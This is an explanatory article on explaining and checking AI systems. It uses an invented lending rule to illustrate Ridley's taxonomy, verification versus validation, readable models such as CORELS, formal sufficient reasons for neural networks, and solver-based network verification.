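# How AI systems are explained and checked: proofs, statistical tests, and standards, audits and policy

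## What are the three ways of explaining an AI system?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of computer science that develops ways for people to understand why an AI system produced a result and judge whether to rely on it. Michael Ridley, a librarian at the University of Guelph in Canada, sorted its methods into proofs, validations and authorisations. These categories appeared first in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), his article in the Association of Research Libraries' *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, and again in his *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Adoption and Advocacy* (2022).

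The need for explanation comes mostly from machine learning, in which a computer works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The resulting rule, called a model, takes in facts about a case and returns a prediction or a decision. Each of those facts, such as an applicant's income, is a feature. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the examples. A neural network is a model that passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic units. A large one contains billions of these adjustable numbers, few of which mean anything on their own.

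People accept this opacity because the models are useful. Schwalbe and Finzel (2023), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, point out that machine learning can handle problems that nobody knows how to specify, as long as there are examples to learn from. No engineer can write down what a pedestrian looks like in every light, but photographs of pedestrians are easy to collect. The opacity becomes a problem when a decision goes against someone. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, gives the example of a refused loan, where the applicant should be able to tell whether the refusal rested on valid criteria or on a proxy for skin colour.

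Even a simple system can be a black box. A rule that a bank keeps secret is as opaque to the customer as a neural network. Ridley cites three barriers to understanding identified by the researcher Jenna Burrell: the owner may conceal how the system works, the user may lack the technical knowledge to follow it, or the model may calculate in a way that has no counterpart in human reasoning. Disclosure removes the first barrier and teaching helps with the second, but neither does much when even experts cannot follow the model's calculations.

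Ridley reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a central figure in the development of neural networks, thinks requiring explanations would be "a complete disaster" and that trust should depend on performance. People cannot explain many of their own decisions either. This is a fair point against anyone who would discard a well-tested model only because it can't be explained, but it doesn't help the refused applicant much. A model that is right about nearly everyone may still be wrong about that applicant, who can't find out from its average accuracy.

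### A rule for lending

An invented lender makes the differences between the methods easier to see. The lender approves a loan if the applicant has savings of at least 20,000, or if the applicant has no past default (a failure to repay an earlier loan) and an income of at least 30,000. A clerk could apply the rule by working down this tree:

```
Past default?
|-- yes: Savings at least 20,000?
|        |-- yes: APPROVE
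|        `-- no:  REFUSE
`-- no:  Income at least 30,000?
         |-- yes: APPROVE
         `-- no:  Savings at least 20,000?
                  |-- yes: APPROVE
                  `-- no:  REFUSE
```

Applicants A and B each have a past default and an income of 45,000. The lender approves A, who has savings of 25,000, and refuses B, who has only 5,000. In both cases the clerk goes straight from the default question to the savings question, because income counts only for people without a default.

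The tree is a readable model, which means a person can follow every step of how it works. Suppose the lender replaces it with a neural network trained on past loans, and the network also refuses B. The output alone doesn't show whether B was refused for the same reason.

### Proofs, validations and authorisations

**Proofs** answer the question "why this decision?" Ridley describes them as testable, traceable and unambiguous explanations, which run through causal links or statements of logic from the data to the decision. B's path down the tree is one: B has a past default, B has less than 20,000 saved, and the lender refuses everyone of whom both are true. Anybody can check each step. (A path may include more than the decision needed. A's savings would have secured approval whatever A's history, and researchers call such a smallest deciding set of facts a sufficient reason.)

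Ridley limits proofs largely to systems that are readable to begin with, such as sets of rules, decision trees and linear regressions, which add up weighted features. In his Association of Research Libraries article, he judged that rule-based and tree-based systems perform worse than machine learning, but noted that some health-care, insurance and public-sector users kept them because they could document how each decision was made. Speith describes this trade-off between readability and performance as a common assumption, and adds that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects it. She argues that readable models can solve most problems satisfactorily, given enough time and expertise.

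Computer scientists also use "proof" in a wider sense than Ridley's definition, to mean an argument that a property holds for every input in a stated set. For example, the lending tree never refuses anyone with 20,000 saved, because both of its refusals lie on the "no" side of a savings question. This argument covers every possible applicant without testing any of them. In principle, a proof of this kind can cover a neural network as well. A proof in either sense is an argument, checkable step by step, that a decision follows from stated reasons or that a property holds throughout a stated set of inputs.

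**Validations** answer a different question: is this claim about the system true? They supply evidence, usually from tests. Ridley discusses four techniques.

- A *feature audit* tries to find the features that weighed most in a prediction. For the neural lender it might show that savings contributed most to B's refusal. Features also act through one another, so an audit that takes them one at a time can miss, say, an address that works through income. Ridley notes that more advanced audits try to trace this indirect influence.
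- *Approximation* means building a simpler model that imitates the complicated one and reading the simple model instead. LIME, a widely used tool, does this. Accuracy may suffer, and what the reader then understands is the imitation.
- *Reproducibility* means that independent researchers can repeat the work and get the same result. Ridley cites a review of studies that used machine learning to screen citations for literature surveys, which found that the published work lacked things a repetition would need, such as access to the datasets and details of the software.
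- *AI explaining AI* puts a second system between the first and its users, to question it or report on it. Researchers have used neural networks this way to generate altered cases in which a model's decision flips. For B that case would have savings of 20,000. The obvious difficulty is that the second system is also a model, and someone has to check it.

Ridley seems right to class feature audits and approximations as validations rather than proofs, even though they too seem to tell B why the lender refused. A separate method produces these explanations after an opaque model has decided. "Savings mattered most" is therefore an estimate, which may be wrong, whereas the path down the tree is the decision procedure itself. So the explanation needs testing as well as the model. Hinton's position also relies on validation, because anyone who trusts a system for its performance needs the performance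 figures to be sound.

**Authorisations** rely on a third party to vouch for a system. The third party supplies a standard, an approval, a prohibition or an audit, which may cover the model, one particular use of it, or the way its developers built it. Ridley starts with voluntary codes, such as the seven principles for algorithmic systems published by the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. The principles include explanation, auditability and testing, but Ridley finds the language tentative because the statement "encourages" explanations and does not require them. He also lists proposals for regulators, including an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration for algorithms, and observed in 2022 that governments had created almost none of them. His remaining examples are audits, in which an examiner inspects a system against agreed goals. The law underlies all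 of these, and it may or may not entitle B to an explanation. For the invented lender, an authorisation might be a licence from a banking supervisor that has reviewed the model.

### Verification is not validation

Ridley's name for the middle family covers two activities that engineers treat separately. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes them in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline that draws on ISO 9000, the international standard for quality management vocabulary. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, the precise statement of what it must or must not do, while validation checks that the system meets the needs of its intended use. NIST adds that validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the user and the setting. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* quotes ISO 9000's definition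 of validation, which also requires objective evidence, so a vendor's assurance is not enough.

The lender's written rule is the specification. To verify the software, a tester checks that it approves an applicant with a past default and exactly 20,000 saved, and refuses the same applicant with 19,999. To validate it, someone has to check whether the people it approves repay their loans. The software could pass every verification test and the lender could still go bankrupt because the 20,000 threshold was wrong.

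The lender trained the neural network on past loans to avoid writing a rule, so there may be no full specification to verify it against. The lender can still check narrower requirements, such as "never refuse an applicant only because of age", but has to rely more heavily on validation.

Ridley uses "validation" and "verification" almost interchangeably. His Association of Research Libraries article introduces the family as "validations or verifications", and the 2022 paper defines validations, then calls them verifications in the next sentence. The earlier article also counts third-party corroboration as verification, which overlaps considerably with authorisation. This does little harm in an overview for librarians, but it matters more to a buyer, because a vendor who calls a product "verified" may mean only that it meets the vendor's own specification.

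NIST says that AI specialists also use some of the key terms inconsistently. In August 2026 it published a draft method for evaluating AI systems, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, and was still inviting comments on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

### Other ways to sort explanations

Most classifications of XAI use technical criteria. The most common distinction is between local explanations, which concern a single decision, and global ones, which concern the whole model. B's path is a local explanation, and the full tree is a global one. Speith remarks that a very large tree may be too much for anyone to take in, even though a single path through it is still easy to trace.

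Speith reviewed eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that proposed or used such taxonomies. They generally distinguished between local and global explanations, between models that are explainable from the start and explanations produced after training, and between methods that work on any model and those tied to one type. But some sorted methods by how they extract information and others by what they deliver (a ranking of features, a simpler model, a set of examples), and different taxonomies sometimes put the same method in different places. Speith doubts that any one of these approaches is enough to organize the field.

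These schemes help people choose a technique, but the distinctions they share leave out regulators and auditors. Ridley's scheme includes them because it sorts explanations by what supports them, though this is also its most contestable feature.

### Does a certificate explain anything?

Suppose B asks why the lender refused the loan, and the lender points to its licence. The licence is the same for A and B, so it cannot explain the difference between them, which is what B wants to know. The computer scientist Tim Miller, on whom Ridley draws, holds that people who ask "why?" normally mean "why this and not that?" In that sense of "why", an authorisation does not explain the decision.

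Ridley takes a broader view of explanation. For him, how good an explanation is depends on who needs it and what they need it for. Developers care about performance, regulators about policy, and lay users about trust and accountability. In a later article, *Explainable AI*, he describes explainability as one path to trust and accountability, and says that users should be able to act on explanations and challenge them. If the purpose of an explanation is to give people grounds for relying on a system, a competent examiner's approval can serve that purpose.

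Two papers support the claim about trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) distinguishes intrinsic trust, which comes from a model's decision process, from extrinsic trust, which comes from evaluating its behaviour, and allows that expert opinion can give non-experts extrinsic trust. *The Sanction of Authority* (2021) goes further and argues, from the sociology of trust, that people in complex societies trust institutions to maintain working safeguards instead of assessing each system they depend on.

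Still, this defends authorisation as a ground for trust, and it's a stretch to call every such ground an explanation. The Association for Computing Machinery's statement distinguishes the two, holding that institutions should be responsible for their algorithms' decisions even where nobody can explain in detail how the algorithms reached them. Ridley's own test also supports the distinction, since B can neither act on a licence nor use it to challenge the refusal. The classification works better as a list of ways to explain *or check* a system.

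A recent mathematical result shows how much can hang on the difference. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, proved that two models can match on every certificate computed from their predictions and still decide differently in use. The construction is simple. Take a lender that computes a score $s(x)$ for each application $x$ and approves high scores. Add a feature $v$, perhaps a code on the form, that happens to be 0 for every application in the test data. One model ignores $v$. The other gives it a weight $W$, so its score is

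$$s'(x) = s(x) + W \cdot v(x).$$

On the test data $v(x) = 0$, so the two models' scores are equal, and so is every measure of accuracy or confidence derived from them. Once applications with $v(x) = 1$ arrive, the second model's scores shift by $W$ and some of its decisions flip.

Shakhovska and colleagues present this as proof that such a pair can exist, but do not claim that deployed models typically contain a feature of this kind. The result also does not apply to an examiner who can inspect the model's weights, where $W$ would be visible. In the lending tree, the same trick would show up as an extra question. The theorem does rule out any pre-deployment certificate against this kind of failure that is based only on sampled predictions. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that when a vendor keeps the model's internals closed, someone with access has to do the certification, for instance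 through an audit on the vendor's premises or an agreement with an outside evaluator.

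## When can a decision be traced step by step to its reasons?

The clerk in the lending example can trace a decision because the lender wrote its rule in a form that a person can follow. People could also trace the decisions of many early AI programs, called expert systems, which stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules and chained them together to reach a conclusion. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s, tried to identify the bacteria behind a serious infection and recommended antibiotics. When it asked for a test result, the physician could type WHY to see the rule that used that result. Typing HOW after a conclusion showed the rules behind it. These answers were faithful to how the program worked because they came from the same rules that produced the diagnosis.

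A trace shows which rules a system applied, but not whether the rules are good. The lending tree, for example, doesn't explain why the savings threshold is 20,000 and not 15,000.

### Readable models that a computer learns

Specialists don't have to write the rules. An algorithm can learn a readable model from data, usually as a small decision tree, a rule list or a linear score. The lender's rule fits all of these forms. As a rule list, which a clerk reads from the top until a line applies, it looks like this:

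```
if savings at least 20,000       then APPROVE
else if past default             then REFUSE
else if income at least 30,000   then APPROVE
else                             REFUSE
```

The same rule can be written as a linear score. An applicant gets 2 points for savings of at least 20,000, 1 point for having no past default and 1 point for an income of at least 30,000, and the lender approves anyone with 2 points or more. A scores 3 and B scores 1, so the lender approves only A. The tree, the list and the score give the same decision for every possible applicant.

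The best-known test of a learned rule list concerns COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score at sentencing. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, ran their algorithm, CORELS, on records from Broward County, Florida, published by the news organisation ProPublica. It produced a list of three rules, which predict a new offence within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list predicts no new offence for everybody else.

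To test it, Angelino and colleagues split the data into ten parts, learned a list from nine of them and measured its accuracy on the tenth, then repeated this until every part had served as the test. The lists were right for 66.5% of people on average, and COMPAS for 66.0%. The difference is too small to show that the lists are better, and Angelino and colleagues claim only that the two are about equally accurate. The secrecy and complexity of COMPAS therefore brought no visible gain in accuracy on these data. But both methods are wrong for about one person in three, so matching COMPAS does not make the three rules a good basis for keeping someone in jail.

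CORELS also proves something about its own output. It looks for the rule list $d$ that minimizes

$$R(d) = \text{error}(d) + \lambda K,$$

where $\text{error}(d)$ is the share of training cases the list gets wrong, $K$ is the number of rules and $\lambda$ is a penalty that keeps the list short. There are far too many possible lists to try them all. The algorithm gets around this by building lists from the top and abandoning hopeless ones early. Suppose the best complete list so far has $R = 0.35$, and an unfinished list with two rules has already misjudged 34% of the cases, with $\lambda = 0.01$. Later rules apply only to people whom the earlier rules did not catch, so they can't undo those mistakes. Every list that starts this way must have $R$ of at least $0.34 + 0.02 = 0.36$, and CORELS can discard all of them together. When it has examined or discarded every list, the best one left is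 certain to be optimal. On the data sets that Angelino and colleagues tried, which held thousands of cases, the algorithm usually found the optimal list in seconds and finished the proof in about ten minutes.

This certificate covers only the training data and rule lists made from a fixed set of conditions. It guarantees nothing about new defendants, so the tests on held-out data were still necessary. Angelino and colleagues also warn against making policy with such lists, because they predict outcomes without identifying causes. But everyone can see what the list does. A defendant's lawyer can object that it treats men and women aged 19 differently, and does not have to work this out from the outputs.

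### Do readable models perform worse?

CORELS is a machine learning method that produces rules, which complicates Ridley's judgment that rule-based and tree-based systems perform worse than machine learning. That judgment is much more plausible for rules that specialists wrote by hand than for rules that an algorithm has optimized over thousands of records.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, disputes the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability, mainly for structured data, meaning tables whose columns stand for something, such as age or number of prior offences. She argues that simple models often do as well as neural networks on such data once someone has prepared it properly. A widely copied diagram from the US defence research agency DARPA shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises, and Rudin criticizes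 it because it isn't based on data. She also doubts that anyone could draw it fairly, since it would make little sense to compare a tree-learning algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 and attribute the difference to readability.

Rudin argues that making a model readable can raise its accuracy. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records that included cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Performance improved more when the team could see what a model was doing, notice problems in the data, correct them and train again. Their most accurate models were simple ones. A benchmark that tests every algorithm on the same finished table leaves out this process.

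Readable models may also lose less accuracy when they move from testing to everyday use. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and Rudin notes that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms will contain an error. If the errors are independent, the share is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%. For a model that needs only age, sex and prior offences, it is about 3%. Not every typing error changes a score, but some have apparently affected bail decisions.

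Still, much of this evidence comes from projects in which Rudin took part (she is also an author of CORELS), and all of it predates the neural networks that people now train on tables. She reports never having met a high-stakes problem that required a black box. She has worked on many such problems, so her experience is informative, but it isn't a systematic survey. For images, she concedes that deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, brings major gains, and she claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy, for instance by having the model reason from similar past cases. A person still can't follow the whole working of such a model. Readable models fall even further short with text, where nobody has written one that can translate or draft a letter nearly as well as a large language model.

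So Ridley's generalization holds for images and text but looks doubtful for tables. CORELS takes minutes to run, so a lender or court with tabular data can test the generalization on that data. It seems fair to expect anyone who wants to use an opaque model for such a decision to show first that a readable one did worse on the same data.

### What is enough to fix a decision?

The three versions of the lending rule always reach the same decision, but they give different traces for A. The tree goes through the default question and then the savings question, the list stops at savings, and the score adds two points for savings and one for income. A trace therefore depends partly on how someone wrote the rule. To avoid this, an explanation of A's approval has to depend only on which applicants the rule approves.

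Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, give the standard definition. Let $x$ be a case and $f(x)$ the decision on it. Choose a set $S$ of facts about the case, hold them as they are in $x$, and fill in all the other facts from any other possible case $z$. The combined case is $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$. The facts in $S$ are enough to fix the decision if

$$f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every possible } z.$$

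The complete application always meets this condition, so the useful sets are those that no longer meet it if any fact is removed. Such a set is called a sufficient reason, or abductive explanation.

A's savings of 25,000 meet this definition by themselves. No set without savings meets it, because B has the same default and income but was refused.

For B, who has savings of 5,000, the sufficient reason is the default together with the low savings. Given both, income makes no difference. Neither is enough alone, because without the default B's income of 45,000 would secure approval, and with savings of 20,000 the default would no longer matter.

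Those two alterations are a kind of explanation. A contrastive reason is a set $S$ of facts such that changing only those facts can change the decision, or in symbols, $f(z_S; x_{\bar S}) \neq f(x)$ for some $z$. B's refusal has two irreducible contrastive reasons, the default and the savings. The savings are the more useful reason to B, who can save more money but cannot undo a default. A contrastive reason leaves out how far the fact has to change, so B would also want the figure of 20,000.

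Every sufficient reason shares at least one fact with every contrastive reason. If they had no fact in common, someone could reverse the decision by changing the contrastive reason while keeping the sufficient reason fixed, so the sufficient reason would not be sufficient. This is why B's sufficient reason must include both the default and the savings.

A decision can have several sufficient reasons. Applicant C has no default, an income of 45,000 and savings of 25,000. The savings alone guarantee approval, and so do the income and the lack of a default together. Both sets of reasons are irreducible, but one is shorter. Whether a computer has to find the shortest set or just any irreducible one greatly affects how long the search takes.

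### Redundant paths

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) studies, in theory and in practice, redundant paths such as A's, which includes an unneeded default question. This redundancy is a problem for the usual view that a tree explains itself, because a customer who reads the path may conclude that the default affected the decision.

No tree for this rule avoids redundancy, whatever the order of its questions, because every applicant's path includes the first question. If that question is about default or income, A's path contains a fact that A's approval did not need. If it is about savings, it is redundant for an applicant with no default, an income of 45,000 and savings of 5,000, whose clean record and income are enough for approval.

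The number of unnecessary questions on a path can also be large. For example, a lender might approve anyone who either has 20,000 in savings or passes ten other checks, using a decision tree that goes through the ten checks first. An applicant who passes nine checks, fails the tenth and has the savings is approved after eleven questions, although only the savings question was needed.

A computer can trim a path quickly. It frees one fact at a time and follows both branches wherever the tree tests a freed fact. If every branch still ends in the same decision, the computer drops the fact. For A, freeing the default and then the income always leads to approval, but freeing the savings can lead to a refusal, so only the savings stay. Izza and colleagues give several algorithms for explaining tree paths, including one that traverses the tree and one that translates the problem into a restricted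 form of logic.

### Finding reasons in a neural network

The definition of a sufficient reason mentions only the inputs and the decision, so it also applies to a neural network, which has no branches to follow. In 2019 the computer scientist Alexey Ignatiev and two colleagues published an algorithm for finding such reasons. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes it as follows.

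1. Translate the network into equations. In the networks they consider, a unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it isn't. This takes a few linear constraints and one on/off variable per unit.
2. Fix every input at its value in the case to be explained.
3. Free one input, so that it can take any value in its range, and have a solver search for values that change the decision. A solver is a program that either finds values satisfying a set of constraints or proves that none exist.
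4. If no such values exist, leave the input free for good. Otherwise fix it again. Then go on to the next input.

The inputs still fixed at the end form a sufficient reason, because the solver has proved that no values of the free inputs can change the decision. This reason is also irreducible, meaning that every input in it is needed. When the algorithm tried freeing each one, all the others were still fixed, possibly along with inputs it freed later, and the decision could still change.

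The order in which the algorithm tests the inputs affects which reasons it returns. For C, if the algorithm starts with savings, it frees them, because the clean record and the income are enough, and it then has to keep both. If it starts with income, it frees the income, then the clean record, and returns the savings alone.

*Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) uses a credit decision as an example. If a good loan history and current employment are a sufficient reason for approval, the network approves every applicant who has both, whatever their age or income. Explanations from the imitation models described earlier don't guarantee this, and neither do feature attributions such as Shapley values, which assign each input a share of the network's output.

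The guarantee takes a lot of computing time because the algorithm needs a solver call for every input, and each call may have to consider a huge number of on/off combinations. Gomes and colleagues tested it on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, using a network with six layers of only eight units each. Explaining 20 images took 9,171 seconds, or more than seven minutes per image. Their own version first calculates rough limits on what each unit can output, which often makes the solver call unnecessary, and it reduced the total to 2,513 seconds. On the smallest digit network, though, the extra calculation increased the time from 1,456 to 2,444 seconds. Queiroz and colleagues tried dividing the range of an input into slices and simplifying the network within each one. This saved about 40% of the time at best, and small networks often became slower to explain.

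### Why shorter reasons are harder to find

These long running times have a theoretical explanation. For a decision tree, a computer can find *an* irreducible sufficient reason in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But finding the *shortest* one is NP-hard. For such problems, the work required by every known algorithm grows exponentially in the worst cases, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can avoid this. Checking one set of facts against a tree is easy, but the number of sets to compare doubles with each additional fact.

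The shortest sufficient reason is even harder to find for neural networks, because checking even one set of inputs means searching through all the values that the free inputs could take. Bassan and colleagues report that the problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, which places it one level above NP in the usual ranking of difficulty. The shortest contrastive reason is easier in both cases: it can be found in polynomial time for trees and is NP-hard for networks. These are worst-case results, and particular networks may be easier, but they make it unlikely that a better algorithm will find shortest reasons quickly for every network.

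The condition "for every possible $z$" covers cases that will hardly ever occur, which can make a reason very long. A weaker condition requires only that the decision stay the same with probability at least $\delta$, say 95%, when the free facts vary as they do among real applicants. The weaker condition makes the problem harder for trees, where finding even an irreducible reason becomes NP-hard.

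Under the strict definition, a sufficient set of facts stays sufficient when another fact is added, and the method of freeing one input at a time depends on this. This no longer holds when sufficiency is defined by probability. In the lending example, suppose the lender approves 70% of all applicants but only 30% of those with a past default. If A's reason contains no facts, the probability of approval is 70%, and adding A's default lowers it to 30%. As a result, an input that had to stay fixed at one point in the method may turn out to be unnecessary later.

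Bassan and colleagues prove that global reasons, which concern the model's decisions on average over many cases, are easier to find. A computer can find an irreducible global reason in polynomial time, even for a neural network, if a fixed data set stands in for the population. This may help a regulator who wants to know which facts the lender's decisions generally depend on, but it doesn't explain why the lender refused B.

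### Freeing pixels in batches

Another way to reduce the work is to let the free inputs vary only a little. VERIX+, a tool from 2024, does this for image classifiers. It tests pixels in groups rather than one by one, and splits a group in half whenever its pixels can't all be left free together. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) developed a faster way to choose the groups.

It isn't safe to test pixels separately and then free all those that passed. For example, the lender approves C if only the savings vary or only the income varies, but if both vary, both may be too low and the lender would refuse C.

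FAME deals with this by giving each pixel a price. From bounds on the network's output, it calculates how much pixel $j$ could at worst help a rival class $i$ to catch up with the class the network chose. Call this $c_{ij}$, and let $m_i$ be the lead over that rival which the bounds guarantee for the original image. A group $A$ of pixels can safely go free if

$$\sum_{j \in A} c_{ij} \le m_i \quad \text{for every rival class } i.$$

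In an example from the paper, FAME must protect leads of 10 and 20 over two rivals. Freeing each of three pixels could reduce those leads by at most (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3) respectively. FAME first frees the third pixel, which uses up at most 30% of either lead. It can then free the first, for a total of (5, 11). Freeing the second as well would raise the total for the first rival to 12, more than the lead of 10, so that pixel stays fixed. After freeing a group, FAME recalculates the bounds under tighter limits on how many further pixels may vary, which often allows it to free more. Because the bounds are cautious, some of the pixels still fixed may be unnecessary, and a final run of VERIX+ removes those.

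Boumazouza and colleagues compared VERIX+ alone with this combination on two small networks for handwritten digits and two for traffic signs. The fully connected networks link each unit to every unit in the next layer, and the convolutional ones apply the same small filters across the whole image.

| Network | Size of reason, VERIX+ alone | Time | Size of reason, FAME with VERIX+ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
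| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 14 s | 224 | 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 57 s | 114 | 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56 s | 333 | 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185 s | 322 | 138 s |

The paper describes the reasons as consistently smaller, but on one of the traffic-sign networks the average grew from 313 to 333. The method allows this because two irreducible reasons for the same decision can differ in size, as C's do. The gain in speed is more convincing, though the digit network in the second row has only 20 units in its hidden fully connected layer and would count as tiny today.

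In a test on a deeper network, which classified colour photographs of 1,024 pixels, exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME without the exact final step always finished, but its main search took about 32 minutes on average on a powerful graphics processor. Boumazouza and colleagues report that this search freed 476 pixels on average, and the complete procedure 241. The reason therefore still included about half of the photograph by the first average and about three quarters by the second.

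### What the restriction means

In the digit experiments, each free pixel's brightness could change by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the traffic signs, the limit was 0.01. For a digit, a reason of 114 pixels means that if those pixels stay the same and the other 670 each change by at most 0.05, the network will still classify the image as the same digit. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, such as erasing part of the background or thickening a stroke.

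This is a much weaker statement than the one about A's savings, which held whatever A's income was. Suppose the lender explained B's refusal in the restricted way, letting income and savings each move by up to 5,000. B's savings would stay between 0 and 10,000, and the default would stay fixed because a yes-or-no fact can't change slightly. No change within these limits gets B approved, so the reason is the empty set. This explanation is correct, but B learns from it only that no similar applicant would have been approved.

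For the same reason, Boumazouza and colleagues average only over images where some permitted change alters the decision. Widening the limits on these changes can only add ways to alter it, so a set of pixels sufficient under wide limits is also sufficient under narrow ones, but the reverse may not hold. Anyone comparing the lengths of two such reasons should first check that the limits were the same.

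### Does a reason of 114 pixels help a person?

Presented as a list, the pixels probably wouldn't explain much to a person. Rudin cites the old estimate that people can keep about seven items in mind, give or take two. Single pixels also mean little on their own, unlike "past default" or "low savings", which anyone who has applied for a loan would understand.

The pixels may be more useful when drawn on top of the image. An engineer who finds many of them in an empty corner learns that the network depends on something other than the shape of the digit. The solver has proved that these pixels are enough to fix the decision, but the picture doesn't show what the network did with them, so a person still has no series of steps to follow from the pixels to the digit. Bassan and colleagues cite studies in which people predicted a model's behaviour better from conditions of this sort ("if these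 facts hold, the model decides this way") than from numbers showing how much each input contributed. That advantage presumably depends on the conditions being short.

Newer methods produce reasons that are even harder to read. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method that explains a decision with a formula describing a whole region of cases with the same decision. Unlike a list of fixed inputs, the formula can express a trade-off, such as a higher income making up for lower savings.

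The method gets its speed from the on/off variables. Each hidden unit is either on or off for the case being explained, and the solver can fix chosen units in that state to avoid checking most of the combinations. The explanation must then include the condition that those units stay in that state, because without it the explanation might not be true of the real network. Alternatively, the solver can try the observed state first without fixing it. A mixed version looks for a slightly altered case with a different decision, then fixes every unit except those that switch between the two cases.

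Kolárik and colleagues tested this on networks with up to 14 layers of 50 units. On the heart-attack data, the earlier method they built on never finished for networks with more than four layers. Their method also beat VERIX, the predecessor of VERIX+, on the image data, but they could not get VERIX+ to run on their tests and did not compare their method with FAME. The formulas can take up megabytes. They argue that this does not matter, because other programs can turn a formula into a picture within seconds. However, the picture is only a summary of the proof, and the person looking at it has to trust the program that made it.

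Exact reasons are more promising for networks with few inputs that each mean something. Gomes and colleagues found that, on a data set about wines with 13 measurements, the original one-input-at-a-time algorithm took less than five seconds to explain 18 decisions of a six-layer network, with every free input allowed to vary over its entire range. A lender with a small network could give B an exact reason at that speed, perhaps the default and the low savings again. But Rudin expects a readable model to do just as well on a table of meaningful facts about applicants, so the lender should find out whether it needs the network.

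## How is a property of a neural network proved?

To show that some facts are a sufficient reason for a decision, a solver has to consider every case that shares those facts and find none with a different outcome. The same kind of search can establish other properties of a network. Someone chooses a region $X$ of inputs and a condition on the output, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that

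$$f(x) \text{ meets the condition for every } x \in X,$$

where $f$ is the network. If the claim is false, the verifier should find a counterexample, which is an input in the region whose output breaks the condition. For the neural lender, the region might contain every applicant with savings of at least 20,000, and the condition might be that the network approves the loan. A glance at the two refusals was enough to prove this for the lending tree. A network has no branches to look at, so the verifier has to work from its arithmetic.

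### A network small enough to check by hand

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, explain their method on a network with one input $x$ and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

Suppose $x$ can be anything from −1 to 1, and the claim is that $y$ is at most 1. The claim is true, because one of the units is always zero and $y$ is just $x$ without its sign. (Katz and colleagues write that the output always equals the input, which is right only when $x$ isn't negative.)

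The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest value of each unit and uses these to calculate the range of the next layer. Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the claim, because the calculation treats the units as independent. It allows both to equal 1 at once, which would require $x$ to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

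Linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on $x$. It replaces the bent graph of a unit with straight lines above and below it. Between −1 and 1, the graph of $h_1$ never rises above the line that joins its two ends, and the same goes for $h_2$:

$$h_1 \le \frac{x+1}{2}, \qquad h_2 \le \frac{1-x}{2}.$$

Adding the two lines cancels $x$ and leaves $y \le 1$, which proves the claim. In a larger network, a unit receives a total $z$ that lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$. The upper line is then $u(z-l)/(u-l)$.

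Branch and bound cuts the region into pieces and bounds the output on each one. If the verifier splits this region at $x = 0$, then $h_1$ is zero in the left half and $h_2$ is zero in the right half. Interval bounds, the weakest method, then give $y \le 1$ in both halves, which is enough to prove the property.

Some claims can't be proved with the straight lines alone and need the split. For example, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are never both 0.4 or more, but at $x = 0$ the lines allow each unit to be as high as 0.5, when both are actually zero. A single split at zero proves the claim.

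So a verifier that relies on bounds alone may fail to prove a true claim. If it calculates the bounds correctly, though, it is sound, meaning that it never declares a false claim proved. Branch and bound can settle every claim of this kind about a network built from such units, because after enough splits each unit is either on or off throughout each piece, which makes the network linear there. But with $n$ units there may be as many as $2^n$ pieces.

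### Why nobody expects a fast general method

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. This means the problem is NP-hard, like finding a decision tree's shortest sufficient reason, but anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it.

For the other half, they turned a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. The puzzle consists of clauses with three parts, such as "p or q or not r", and asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single unit can evaluate this clause:

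$$c = 1 - \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - (p + q + (1 - r))\bigr).$$

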